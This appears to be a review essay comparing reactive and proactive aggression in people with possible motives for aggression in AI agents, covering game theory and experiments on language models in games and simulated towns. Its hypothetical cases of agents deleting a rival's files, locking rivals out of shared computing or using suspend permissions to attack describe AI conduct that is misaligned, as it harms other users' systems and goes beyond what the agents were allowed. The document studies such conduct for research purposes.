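Bandura's best-known experiments come closest to changing reward alone. In 1965 he showed nursery-school children a film of an adult hitting and shouting at an inflatable doll. Some children saw an ending in which another adult rewarded the attacker, some saw the attacker scolded, and the rest saw no consequences. Children who had seen the scolding copied fewer of the attacks when they were left with the doll. Bandura then offered all the children juice and stickers for each attack they could reproduce, and the difference between the groups disappeared. The children who had seen the scolding had learned the attacks as well as the others, but had not expected to gain anything by copying them.

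Seeing the attacker rewarded made no difference compared with seeing no consequences. So in the first part of the experiment, expecting punishment reduced aggression but expecting a reward did not increase it, though the stickers did later. Attacking a doll harms nobody, so it may be closer to rough play than to taking another child's blocks.

In 1970, Russell Geen and Robert Pigg had participants give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Those whom the experimenter praised for doing so gave more and stronger shocks than those he didn't praise. The victim had not provoked either group, so the extra shocks can't have been retaliation. Praise is a reward, but it also reveals what the experimenter wants, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

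Both experiments support the less controversial half of the claim about payoff, that people will aggress without provocation or anger if they gain from it. They do not test prediction 4. Testing whether payoff affects reactive aggression would require provoking people and then varying what retaliation gets them. The model of outcome expectancies and values implies that angry people will retaliate less when they lose more by it, but the standard Point Subtraction task shows only that some of them will retaliate at a loss.

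### Whether setting a noise level is aggression

Critics have long doubted that these games measure aggression. James Tedeschi and Brian Quigley argued in the 1990s that participants may be competing, returning what they received, or doing what the cover story seems to require. Both players have apparently agreed to a game with noise in it, so they may see turning up the volume as a legitimate move, like a punch in boxing. In the game that Lin et al. used, the lowest noise setting was 1, so pupils could not choose to do no harm.

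Some participants also doubt that the opponent is real. Brugman and colleagues excluded eight of the 98 men in the first study and 14 of the 80 patients in the second for this. Excluding them is reasonable, since nobody can be aggressive towards an opponent he knows is imaginary. But when the researchers put the eight men back in, the result for reactive aggression was no longer statistically significant.

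Scoring is another problem. Researchers have used the average volume, the average length, only the highest settings, or only the first round, and Malte Elson and colleagues have shown that this choice can change the conclusions drawn from the same data. Brugman and colleagues write that there are no guidelines, and that they used a statistical analysis to group the rounds to avoid picking the most favourable score.

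The games and the questionnaires also disagree, which is more worrying for the theory. In the 2015 study, reactive aggression in the game had a correlation of 0.00 with reactive aggression on the questionnaire that Raine and colleagues introduced. Proactive scores on the questionnaire didn't help predict proactive noise either. Two things may partly explain this: ordinary men rarely report proactive aggression, which leaves little variation to correlate, and the overlap between reactive and proactive questionnaire scores had been removed. Still, most of the evidence linking beliefs with the two kinds of aggression comes from questionnaires, and an experiment with noise can't simply fill the gaps in that evidence if the two methods measure different things.

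The best evidence in favour of the Taylor task comes from the psychiatric patients, who were mostly violent or sexual offenders. They set considerably louder noise than the ordinary men before anyone had provoked them, but about the same level as those men afterwards. Competitiveness or curiosity alone would not obviously explain why the patients differed, or why they did so only in the unprovoked rounds. But they were also 13 years older on average and less educated, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

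### Retraining hostile attributions

Researchers can also test the role of hostile attribution by reducing it and seeing whether aggression falls. In his first attempt, in the 1970s, Dodge used video cameras to show aggressive 12-year-olds what other children could see, hoping to teach them to take other people's perspectives. This had no effect on their behaviour. He later concluded that such children are good at recognising hostile intentions but have trouble recognising harmless ones, so general practice in perspective-taking did not train the skill they lacked.

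A more recent kind of training, called cognitive bias modification, targets the interpretation itself. In another part of their study, Lin et al. gave 40 easily angered pupils five weekly sessions. A pupil might read that someone had stepped on his foot, complete a sentence about how careless the person was, and then answer whether the person had done it on purpose. If he answered yes, the computer marked him wrong. Afterwards, the trained pupils made fewer hostile attributions and reported less reactive aggression than 40 untrained pupils.

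After five weeks of this, pupils know which answers the researchers consider correct, so questionnaires are a poor test of whether they have changed. *The effects of cognitive bias modification on hostile interpretation bias* (2024), a meta-analysis of 16 randomised studies with 1,449 participants, found that training reduced hostile interpretation by an average of 0.62 standard deviations and aggression by 0.28. But the change in interpretation was significant only on measures that resembled the training, and the change in aggression only when participants reported it themselves. On other measures of aggression the effect was small, and it fell to zero when the researchers left out one study with an exceptionally large effect.

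Another meta-analysis of similar research, *A systematic review with meta-analysis of cognitive bias modification interventions* (2023), reached a more favorable conclusion. It covered 29 trials, including some that trained attention, and found that the training reduced aggression by 0.23 standard deviations. Its abstract recommends the training as effective, although the benefit of retraining interpretations did not hold up after adjusting for participants' initial aggression. The team behind the first meta-analysis replied in *One research question, two meta-analyses, three conclusions* (2024) that the training works for changing interpretations in experiments, but not as a treatment for aggression on its own.

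It is tempting to infer that hostile attribution doesn't cause aggression. That would be too quick, because a modest cause should have a modest effect. In the studies of children that Verhoef and colleagues pooled, hostile attribution had a correlation of about 0.16 with aggression. Suppose the whole of that correlation is causal. Reducing hostile attribution by 0.62 standard deviations should then reduce aggression by

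0.62 × 0.16 ≈ 0.10 standard deviations.

A single trial would need about 3,100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. That is more than twice as many as took part in all 16 studies combined. With the higher correlation of 0.37 that Xu and colleagues found for reactive aggression, the expected reduction is 0.23, and about 600 participants would be enough. The margin of error around the observed reduction of 0.28 includes both expected reductions.

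Even these expectations assume that training changes how people interpret events in daily life, and there is little sign that it does. AlMoghrabi, Franken and colleagues (2021), in *CBM-I Training and Its Effect on Interpretations of Intent*, trained some university students to make kinder attributions and others to make more hostile ones. Neither kind of training carried over to the students' aggression, mood or reading of faces. In *Reducing Aggressive Children's Hostile Attributions*, clinically referred boys did learn to see less hostility in ambiguous faces, but according to Lin et al. they were not significantly less aggressive afterwards. A boy may learn the right answer about a photograph and still feel sure that a classmate bumped into him deliberately. If so, the trials hardly changed the supposed cause of aggression, and their results cannot show whether it has an effect.

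Longer programmes have had more success. *Rumination Mediates the Relation of Hostile Attribution to Psychological Maladjustment* lists several in which hostile attribution and aggression both fell. In one, Cynthia Hudley and Sandra Graham taught African-American boys to look for accidental causes, and teachers afterwards rated the boys as less aggressive. Dodge and his colleagues ran a much larger programme, Fast Track, which began when aggressive children were six and led to fewer crimes and psychiatric problems twenty years later. Dodge attributes this mainly to a reduction in a "defensive mindset" that includes hostile attribution. But Fast Track also addressed parenting, schoolwork and friendships. Because only entry to the programme was randomised, and not which children became less suspicious, the benefit may have come from something else that improved at the same time.

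Training can also test whether hostile attribution matters only for reactive aggression, if researchers measure both kinds. In *Modification of hostile attribution bias reduces self-reported reactive aggressive behavior in adolescents*, Van Bockstaele, van der Molen and colleagues (2020) tested this with 39 highly aggressive adolescents. After five sessions, the trained group reported less reactive aggression than a control group that had only answered the questionnaires, but no less proactive aggression, as the theory predicts. Adolescents who just wanted to please the researchers might have reported less of both, but the training was all about provocations, so they could easily have guessed which answers were supposed to change.

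The trial was also very small. With about 20 adolescents in each group, a simple comparison would miss a real fall of half a standard deviation in proactive aggression roughly two times out of three. The training only "tended to" reduce hostile attribution, so it is less certain that a change in attribution lowered reactive aggression. Van Bockstaele and colleagues call for trials in which the control group also gets some training. Such trials would need reports from someone other than the adolescents, and would need to be much larger to show that reactive aggression falls more than proactive aggression does.

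## Why an AI agent might attack: retaliation, gain and pre-emption

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Suppose a weather service and a bank each have an agent running a long calculation on the same computer cluster, and the weather agent finds that the bank agent has deleted some of its files. The weather agent might delete the bank agent's files in retaliation. It might delete them to free up disk space, which it might have done even if its own files had been left alone. Or it might lock the bank agent out of the cluster before the bank agent can do more damage.

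Deleting files in retaliation resembles reactive aggression, and clearing the disk resembles proactive aggression. Locking the bank agent out would be a pre-emptive attack, which aims to stop a rival from attacking first. There are theoretical reasons, mostly from economics and the study of war, to expect AI agents to attack in each of these ways. None of these reasons requires an agent to feel anger. Here, an agent counts as believing that a rival is hostile if it acts on evidence about the rival's intent.

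### Harming others because it pays

Reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI agents, resembles the learning from success that Bandura described in people. The agent tries out actions, and training makes those that earn more numerical reward more likely. If the weather agent earns reward only for finished forecasts, and deleting other programs' files helps it finish sooner, training will tend to make it delete them, even if the bank agent has done nothing to provoke it.

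In Fontaine and Dodge's terms, the bank's loss has zero outcome value for the weather agent unless the designers included that loss in the reward. The agent could predict the loss exactly and still ignore it, which would be an extreme case of the low concern that Pardini found in callous adolescents.

An agent that attacks for gain need not work out the payoff each time. Reward shapes habits during training, and a habit of deleting files may persist and cause harm even when nothing has provoked the agent and it gains nothing from deleting them.

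A more basic difficulty comes from research on war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, starts from the puzzle that wars are costly, so rational states should be able to find a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. The same puzzle arises for AI agents. Suppose a raid on the bank agent's disk space has a 0.6 chance of success, gains the weather agent 50 points if it succeeds, and costs it 20 points of computing time either way. On average, the raid brings

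0.6 × 50 − 20 = 10 points.

The bank agent expects to lose 30 points if it loses whatever the weather agent gains. Both would do better if the bank agent handed over space worth 20 points. Expected gain therefore explains why an agent would threaten a rival better than why it would attack.

Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, gives three main reasons why even highly capable agents might miss such a bargain. The first is private information. The weather agent may demand too much because it can't tell how well the bank agent could defend itself, and the bank agent may have reason to exaggerate its defences. The second is that neither can make a binding promise, so the weather agent could take the space today and raid the disk tomorrow. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, describe a version of this problem in which each payment makes the aggressor a bigger threat.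 They call it Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid off Danish invaders. The third is that both agents may commit in advance to demands that turn out to be incompatible.

Advanced AI systems might overcome some of these obstacles better than people can. Clifton suggests that they could let rivals inspect copies of themselves, or jointly build a successor designed to keep a treaty. But systems may become able to start a destructive conflict before they can do either. Inspection also would not prevent incompatible commitments.

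Many agents may also never consider a bargain. If training has taught the weather agent only that other programs' files take up space, it may delete the bank agent's files without considering negotiation. The case for the proactive pattern is strongest when the attacker never considers a bargain or the victim cannot offer one.

### Why an agent might hit back

Many AI agents run on language models, which first learn by predicting human text, and a lot of that text is about people taking revenge. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, warns that an agent trained to imitate someone who often retaliates, even when it doesn't benefit them, may come to value retaliation itself. It could learn hostile attribution in the same way.

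But human text also describes people who ask what happened and accept an apology. Developers usually train a language model further before releasing it, and they can filter the examples that an agent imitates. Imitation therefore makes the reactive pattern possible, but we can't infer from this how common that pattern will be.

Retaliation can also increase an agent's reward. If the two agents share the cluster every day, the weather agent can make deletions a net loss for the bank agent by retaliating every time. For example, the bank agent loses overall if a deletion gains it 10 points today but the retaliation takes away 15 tomorrow. The weather agent could learn from reward to retaliate for this reason alone. Its behaviour would look reactive because it always followed a provocation, but its purpose would be to reduce future deletions, just as the boy who hits back may do so because he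 expects the teasing to stop.

Macé and colleagues distinguish this kind of punishment from spite, which they define as an intrinsic motivation, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences. One form of spite is vengefulness, in which an agent values harming those it thinks have wronged it. Vengefulness is closer to human reactive aggression than deterrence is, because a vengeful agent will accept a loss to harm a wrongdoer even when the harm achieves nothing else.

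It is unclear why training would produce vengefulness when deterrence uses fewer resources. One possibility is that a general desire to punish is simpler to learn than a calculation of which punishment will do the most good. Another is that agents learn a strategy called grim trigger, which is to cooperate until a rival's first offence and then punish that rival forever. If every agent in training adopts this strategy, none offends and none has to punish, so training would do nothing to discourage excessive punishment, as Macé and colleagues point out. An agent could finish training without ever offending or punishing and still be disposed to ruin a rival over a minor offence, such as deleting one file.

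Vengefulness can also be useful as a commitment. Once the bank agent has deleted the files, an agent that only cares about its own score may have no reason to give up points for revenge. The bank agent may count on this, unless it knows that its rival is vengeful. That knowledge is essential to the advantage. In the evolutionary models that Macé and colleagues cite, selection doesn't favour such preferences if others can't observe them. The inspections that could help advanced AI systems make peace might therefore also make vengefulness more advantageous.

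Competition can favour a more general spite. Suppose two agents would each score 10 points, but one gives up 2 points to destroy 5 of the other's. The saboteur finishes with 8 and its rival with 5. Sabotage is a disadvantage if developers judge each agent by its own score, but an advantage if they keep whichever of the two scores higher. It is less useful in larger contests. With ten agents, the eight not involved would still score 10 each and beat the saboteur.

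An agent selected in this way might harm others without provocation and even when it gains nothing, so its spite would be neither reactive nor proactive in the usual sense. Macé and colleagues note that a desire to punish wrongdoing is found everywhere in people, but an unconditional wish to harm others is rare. If developers often select agents by relative score, this wish could be more common in AI agents than in people.

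Spite also makes bargains harder to find. In the raid, any transfer between 10 and 30 points leaves both agents better off. If the weather agent also values each point the bank agent loses at half a point, the raid is worth 25 points to it, and it will refuse any transfer below about 17 points. These are still hypotheses about what training could produce. Macé and colleagues are not confident that developers could prevent spite in a system whose goals had already gone wrong.

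### Attacking out of fear

An agent may attack even if it wants neither revenge nor its rival's disk space. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how this can happen between states. Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. For instance, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid other countries' coasts. Similarly, if the weather agent obtains permission to suspend other programs so that it can protect its files, it can also use that permission to attack the bank agent.

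Jervis separates two motives for acting against another state: the gain from exploiting it and the fear of being exploited by it. Gain corresponds to the proactive pattern. Fear depends partly on how a state judges others, and he writes that a state predisposed to see others as a menace will react more strongly and quickly. This resembles hostile attribution. Between the world wars, France saw Germany as a greater threat than Britain did. In the years just after the First World War, France was also willing to give up more for its security than Britain was, and it followed the more belligerent policy.

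Pre-emption is hard to classify as reactive or proactive. It responds to a perceived threat, which is part of the definition of reactive aggression, but it is also planned and aimed at safety, which makes it look proactive. More importantly, it doesn't fit the proposed pairing of perceived intent with reactive aggression and expected payoff with proactive aggression, because a pre-emptive attack depends on both beliefs. An attacker can calmly weigh costs and benefits and still call off the attack on learning that the rival is harmless.

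People also attack pre-emptively. Jervis gives the example of a policeman in a dark alley who meets a suspect apparently holding a weapon. If the policeman shoots first, he may well be frightened, but he needn't be angry. An AI agent could decide to attack first without either emotion.

Fearon illustrates pre-emption with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather they both live in peace than risk a gunfight. Neither can convincingly promise not to shoot the other in the back. Tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move, can't keep the peace either, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

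He also gives a condition for when this problem rules out peace. Let *p*_f be side A's chance of winning if it attacks first and *p*_s its chance if B does, and let *c*_A and *c*_B be the costs of fighting, as shares of what is at stake. No division is stable if

*p*_f − *p*_s > *c*_A + *c*_B.

Suppose two AI agents, A and B, are in a dispute. A wins 80% of the time if it strikes first and 30% if B does, so B wins 70% of the time if it strikes first. Each side also loses the equivalent of 20% of what is at stake by fighting. A will therefore attack unless it gets at least 60% of the stake (80 − 20), and B will attack unless it gets at least 50% (70 − 20). These shares add up to 110%, so at least one agent will attack however the stake is divided.

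Hostile attribution plays no part in this case, because Fearon assumes that both sides know each other's motives perfectly. Each would attack even a rival that had no plan to attack. He doubts that many wars begin this way. Even in July 1914, when European leaders saw a great advantage in striking first, he finds no sign that they thought one side would always have to attack. He thinks first-strike advantages more plausibly worsen other causes of war.

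Perceived intent matters more when each side wants to attack only if it expects the other to. Fearon thinks two states could easily solve this problem by talking. But Baliga and Sjöström show that, without communication, a small chance of meeting a truly aggressive rival can be enough to start a war. They call this the Hobbesian trap.

In an invented example of their model, two agents equally share computing worth 100 points. If they fight, each loses 20 points and the winner takes all the computing. An agent that strikes a peaceful rival wins 80% of the time, so on average it ends up with 60 points and the rival with 0. If both strike, each averages 30. Each agent also has some reluctance to attack, which subtracts further points if it does. Its rival can't see how many, but knows that any number from 9 to 29.5 is equally likely.

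Attacking a peaceful rival brings 10 points more than peace does, so only agents with a reluctance below 10 would do it. They make up about 5% of agents. But being attacked is so harmful that a 5% risk of it makes attacking worthwhile for slightly more reluctant agents too, which raises the share of attackers to about 10%. At that risk, more agents decide to attack, which raises the share to about 14%, and so on until every agent attacks. All of them would have preferred peace to this outcome, and none overestimated how many rivals were truly aggressive.

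The result depends on how reluctant the other agents are. If reluctance ranged from 9 to 59 points, 2% of agents would attack a peaceful rival and the process would stop at about 3%. Most agents would not strike even a rival that was certain to attack. Developers could reduce the danger by training agents to be very reluctant to strike first, although rivals might then exploit them.

Communication can also help. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study a similar problem in which two countries decide whether to acquire weapons. If truly aggressive countries are rare enough, even non-binding talk can reduce the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero. Every country has a reason to claim to be peaceful, because it wants its rival to stay unarmed. In the model, fairly tough countries still announce their toughness, because they also badly want to know what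 the rival will do and the announcement helps them find out. Talk doesn't help if striking first is so advantageous that a country would attack a rival it believed to be peaceful, as Fearon's gunslingers would.

An agent might also attack because it expects a rival to become stronger. Clifton calls this pre-emptive, but Baliga and Sjöström, in their survey of the causes of war, call it preventive and reserve "pre-emptive" for attacks meant to forestall an imminent attack. The rival's present intent matters less in a preventive attack. If the bank agent is due for an upgrade next week, its good behaviour today doesn't guarantee that it will behave well afterwards. Fearon thinks preventive motives have been more common than pre-emptive ones in wars between states.

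### One deletion and two decisions

How much difference a belief about intent makes is easiest to see with two agents that differ in nothing else. Suppose a hostile rival deletes an agent's files with probability 0.9 and a benign one does so by accident with probability 0.2. Before anything happens, a trusting agent thinks there is a 0.1 chance that its rival is hostile, and a wary agent thinks the chance is 0.3. Both then lose some files. If *h* is the agent's initial estimate, the probability that the rival is hostile is now

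0.9*h* / (0.9*h* + 0.2(1 − *h*)).

This gives 0.33 for the trusting agent and 0.66 for the wary one.

Next, suppose an agent that waits loses 100 points if the rival is hostile and nothing if it is benign, while an agent that strikes first loses 40 points in either case. The trusting agent expects to lose 33 points by waiting, so it waits. The wary agent expects to lose 66, so it strikes. Both suffered the same harm and face the same possible losses, and neither is angry. With these numbers, an agent strikes if its initial estimate of the chance that the rival is hostile is above about 0.13, so even agents with estimates of 0.12 and 0.14 would act differently.

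The wary agent isn't necessarily biased. If three in ten of its previous rivals were hostile, 0.3 is a sensible estimate of the chance that a new one is, just as a bullied boy may have good reason to suspect his classmates. Even so, about a third of the rivals it strikes under these conditions will be benign.

Both agents would do better to find out more before acting, if they had time. Suppose an agent can give up 5 points to learn for certain whether its rival is hostile, and then strike only if it is. The wary agent then loses about 31 points on average, compared with 40 if it strikes at once, and the trusting agent loses about 18. Jervis similarly argues that states able to survive a surprise attack can wait for clearer evidence, whereas vulnerable ones may feel they have to act on the first ambiguous sign. An agent with good backups is more like the states that can wait.

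The raid on the bank agent's disk space, by contrast, brings 10 points on average whether the weather agent thinks the bank agent is hostile or benign, because the calculation doesn't include intent. If the bank improves its defences and the chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the raid loses 5 points on average. An agent that only wants the space will then leave the bank agent alone, however hostile it thinks the bank agent is.

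### Three tests

These differences suggest three ways to find out why an agent attacks. Researchers can run the same agent many times and change one detail, which they can't do with a child. The table shows how an agent with each motive would be expected to behave if it understands the situation and acts consistently.

| Motive | The harm proves accidental | The attack becomes more costly | It is the last round |
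|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Still attacks | Stops once it doesn't pay | Attacks if it still pays |
| Pre-emption | Usually stops | Stops once waiting is cheaper | Stops |
| Deterrence | Usually stops | Stops once it doesn't pay | Stops |
| Vengefulness | Stops | Continues up to a limit | Continues |
| General spite | Still attacks | Continues up to a limit | Continues |

**An experimenter could change the evidence of intent and keep the payoffs fixed.** In one version, a log might show that someone told the bank agent to sabotage its rival. In another, it might show that a faulty script deleted the files and would have done so whether the bank agent was hostile or benign. That deletion is no evidence of hostility, so the wary agent's estimate goes back to 0.3. It expects to lose 30 points by waiting and doesn't strike. The new evidence doesn't change the value of the raid, which is still 10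 points.

If the agent attacks less when the harm looks accidental, perceived intent probably matters, but the agent could still be attacking to pre-empt, retaliate against or deter its rival. Changing the rival's apparent intent without changing the payoffs is also difficult, because a hostile rival is likely to do more damage later. A language model may also be imitating the familiar pattern in which people forgive accidents, or guessing what the researchers want, as the pupils in Lin et al.'s experiment might have done.

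An unchanged rate of attack also doesn't prove that the agent wants to gain something. After reading about the faulty script, an agent that began with an estimate of 0.8 would still expect to lose 80 points by waiting, and would attack because it feared its rival. Researchers would need to measure the agent's estimate as well as its behaviour.

Researchers can test an agent's motive by changing the payoffs while keeping the provocation fixed. Only making attacks less worthwhile can't distinguish gain from pre-emption, because it can stop both. The raid stops when its chance of success falls to 0.3, and the wary agent stops if striking first loses it 70 points instead of 40. Jervis's two motives suggest a better version, in which researchers change the possible gain and the agent's vulnerability separately. If backups reduce the loss from waiting when a rival is hostile from 100 points to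 50, the wary agent waits, because it expects to lose 33 points by waiting and 40 by striking first. The raid is as profitable as before. If the space becomes worthless, the raid stops but the wary agent still strikes.

This test can't rule out vengefulness, because even a vengeful agent may forgo revenge if it would lose too many points. An agent willing to give up at most 30 points for revenge will stop when it would lose 40, so it may look like an agent weighing practical benefits. The points may also not reflect what the agent values. If it was instructed to maximise its score, its sensitivity to payoffs may show only that it follows instructions.

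One test for vengefulness is whether an agent still retaliates in a known last round. If the agents will never meet again and no one else will learn what happened, retaliation can't deter anyone. The bank agent must also have no further chance to attack, or a strike could still be pre-emptive. Retaliating must leave the weather agent worse off and bring it no disk space. Otherwise it might attack for gain, knowing that the bank agent can't strike back. Comparing provoked agents with unprovoked ones would then help to separate vengefulness from general spite.

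People often take revenge even when it can't deter the offender from harming them again. In economic games described in a review that Macé and colleagues quote, players punished partners they knew they wouldn't meet again. When people decide how severe a punishment should be, they also pay more attention to whether it fits the offence than to whether it will deter future harm. Revenge may have evolved because it deterred others, even though people now take it for its own sake.

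The same could be true of an AI agent. If it retaliates in the last round, it may be vengeful, but it may also be repeating a habit that worked in earlier rounds, copying how people behave in stories, or doubting that the round is the last. If it stops retaliating in the last round, that is evidence that its earlier retaliation was meant to deter. But a language model may stop because it has learned from its training data that game theorists see no point in last-round punishment, and it might still take revenge in a situation that doesn't look like a game.

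## Experiments with AI agents in games and simulated conflicts

Few researchers have tried to distinguish gain, pre-emption and revenge as motives for aggression in AI agents. Most relevant experiments had other aims, such as simulating human societies or checking whether a model was safe, so they vary only some of the conditions that the tests of intent, payoff and the last round require. Nearly all used language models, several of which are now old. Their results are better evidence of what training can produce than of how current agents behave.

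### How language models judge motives

An agent that is quick to see malice in others is likely to retaliate and attack pre-emptively more often. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) compares how readily language models and people attribute malice to others. In one scenario, Stephan, an employee at an insurance company, learns that his colleagues have misled customers. He either keeps quiet or reports it to his managers, the regulator or a newspaper. In an earlier study, 201 people had explained in their own words why he acted that way. Wu and Shi had Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small model, complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version of the story.

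People named a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues in 8.5 to 16.3% of their answers, depending on the version, while Gemma did so in 0 to 1%. Each version had only about 50 human participants, so the lowest human figure represents about four people, but the difference appeared in all four versions. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, Gemma named a wish to harm in 55 to 93% of its completions. With an irrelevant sentence about an armchair instead, the figure was 0 to 7%. So Gemma readily inferred malice when the story supplied a reason for it, but rarely did otherwise.

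Ratings showed a similar difference. In a second scenario, about a doctor who reports a colleague's fraud, Gemma rated the doctor's intent to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did on a six-point scale. Four of Anthropic's Claude models also rated it lower when the doctor reported the fraud, by 0.08 to 1.71 points.

A model might recognise malice but not report it. To check this, Wu and Shi trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool that estimates from a model's internal activity how strongly it represents an idea. On their scale, stories that state an intent to harm outright score 1. For a doctor who reported the fraud inside the clinic, the probe gave 0.10 and Gemma's own rating was −0.02, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the story did state the intent, the probe's reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01, so it could detect malice. An earlier version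 of Gemma that had not been trained to be a helpful assistant showed no stronger internal signs of recognising malice. The comparison was rough, but it does not support the idea that this later training removed the model's suspicion of malice.

Gemma was judging as a third party that nobody had harmed, and it had no way to retaliate. The doctor also acted deliberately, so Gemma had to judge why he did it, whereas studies of hostile attribution usually test whether people think a harm was deliberate. The experiment therefore measures a belief about motive but does not run any of the three tests. It suggests that a language model may start out less suspicious than people, but that a record of old grievances, such as a log of deleted files, could quickly change its judgement.

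### Agents told that a rival group is dangerous

In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) changed what agents believed about a rival group and observed how the agents behaved. They split 25 agents into two groups with no history between them and put them in a simulated town for three days, where the agents made plans, met and talked. In some runs, the agents repeatedly received messages saying that the other group threatened their safety and resources (a realistic threat). In others, the messages described a threat to their values and traditions (a symbolic threat), or both kinds of threat. In the remaining runs, the messages denied both threats.

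The realistic threat increased hostile acts more than the symbolic one did. Their coefficients were 0.33 and 0.16 in a statistical model of how often such acts occurred. If the coefficients compare agents who read that they were threatened with agents who read the denial, the threats increased hostile acts per hour by about 39% and 17%, respectively. Adding the symbolic threat to the realistic one made almost no difference. Hostility peaked early and then tended to fall, even though the messages continued. It was also lower after hours with more friendly contact between the groups.

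Nobody offered the agents anything for being hostile, so gain doesn't easily explain the increase. Pre-emption explains it better, but not fully, because one of the hostile acts was to interrupt a discussion and denounce the other group, which would be unlikely to stop an attack.

The experiment only partly tests the effect of intent, because the messages changed the stakes as well as the rival's apparent intentions. They also told agents what to feel, as in "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B", so an agent that then behaves aggressively may be playing the character it was given. The other agents read a denial of the threat, so some of the difference may come from telling them to feel safe.

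Abdurahman and colleagues also altered the model's internal activity directly. They recorded this activity while the model followed instructions to respond in a hostile way, did the same for non-hostile responses, and subtracted one from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's activity, and adding it while the model runs is called steering. Steering towards hostility raised the average hostility of the model's responses to new encounters from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale, and steering away from hostility lowered it to 1.40.

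That is a large effect, but the direction came from hostile responses, so it shows that researchers can increase hostility without showing what normally increases it. Steering with the realistic and symbolic threat messages tests the supposed cause more directly, and it raised hostility by much less, 0.55 and 0.78 standard deviations respectively. The symbolic threat had the larger effect here, whereas the realistic one did in the town. The steering therefore confirms that representing a threat can increase hostility, but doesn't explain why realistic threats mattered more in the town.

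The agents ran on Mistral's models, which the researchers chose because popular models such as ChatGPT and Claude suppress hostility. The hostility in the town is therefore weak evidence of how hostile agents built on those popular models would be.

### Forgiveness after one defection

In repeated games, another player's actions can leave a model itself worse off. The usual game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, both score 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0.

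In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 play ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that first defection, which looks like the grim trigger strategy.

Greed would produce the same behaviour, however. With the points above, defecting for nine rounds against a player who always cooperates earns 45 points, while cooperating earns 27. Akata and colleagues ran a variation that helps separate the two explanations. They told GPT-4 in advance that the program would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in every round, including the first, which revenge can't explain because GPT-4 had not yet lost anything.

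In another variation, Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, and it started cooperating again in the third round. Of these games, this variation comes closest to testing the effect of perceived intent, because it offered an innocent explanation for the defection while the loss and the possible scores stayed the same. Gain alone doesn't explain the change, since a player who only wanted points would exploit a forgiving opponent whether or not the first defection was a mistake. But GPT-4 may also have taken the remark as a hint or imitated human forgiveness. The researchers didn't tell it that this particular defection was an accident, or separately ask what it believed about the other player's intent.

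Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments in which language models played one another and simple programs, and collected almost 32,000 decisions. In each tournament, a match had a fixed chance of ending after every round. They told the models this chance and varied it across tournaments to change how likely the players were to meet again.

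That chance changes what pays. Suppose the opponent uses grim trigger, and the match ends after each round with probability *p*. On average, cooperating throughout earns

3 / *p* points,

while defecting throughout earns

5 + (1 − *p*) / *p* points.

If *p* is 10%, cooperating scores 30 points and defecting scores 14. If *p* is 75%, defecting scores higher, with about 5.3 points to 4. The tournaments also stopped every match at 30 rounds, which barely affects the comparison. The table gives the share of rounds in which two of the models cooperated.

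| Chance of the match ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Google's Gemini behaved as the calculation predicts, and almost stopped cooperating when another round was unlikely. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini became more cooperative, although this lost it points. The experiment tests whether defection depends on payoff, and it suggests that Gemini mostly defected when doing so earned more points. Gemini cooperated in only 2% of rounds in the shortest matches, so most of its defections there can't have been responses to being wronged. But Payne and Alloui-Cros prompted the models to maximise their total score, so Gemini may have been following instructions. They also ran each tournament only once.

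After each phase of a tournament, players that scored above average could gain copies, and those below average could lose them. When matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16 and GPT-4o mini was eliminated, although their final average scores were close, at 2.207 and 2.171 points per move. Selection by relative score can thus spread exploitation even when it earns hardly more than cooperation. How fast it spread depended on the researchers' rule for assigning copies, which squared each player's relative score.

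Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, played in only one of the tournaments and was the most forgiving of the three. It often cooperated again after being exploited or after successfully defecting itself. GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini came from the same company but behaved in opposite ways, so neither shows how language models in general respond to a defection. Their experiments also differed in set-up. GPT-4 was told how many rounds there were and answered with a single letter, whereas GPT-4o mini wasn't told when a match would end and wrote out its reasons first.

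Other studies found similarly varied behavior. According to *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people usually do in this game. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), describing the players as "fair" or "selfish" changed the outcome. Two fair players cooperated nearly 100% of the time over five rounds, but cooperation fell below 20% when a fair player met a selfish one. Neither kind of player was likely to cooperate again once both had defected.

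The prisoner's dilemma can't show whether an agent is vengeful, even with a known last round. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) compares games with a known and an unknown number of rounds, which can show whether agents care about future rounds. But in the last round, defecting scores 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so a vengeful player and a selfish one would both defect. To distinguish them, researchers would need to add a punishment that lowers the punisher's own score, and offer it only after the last defection.

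### Scarce apples

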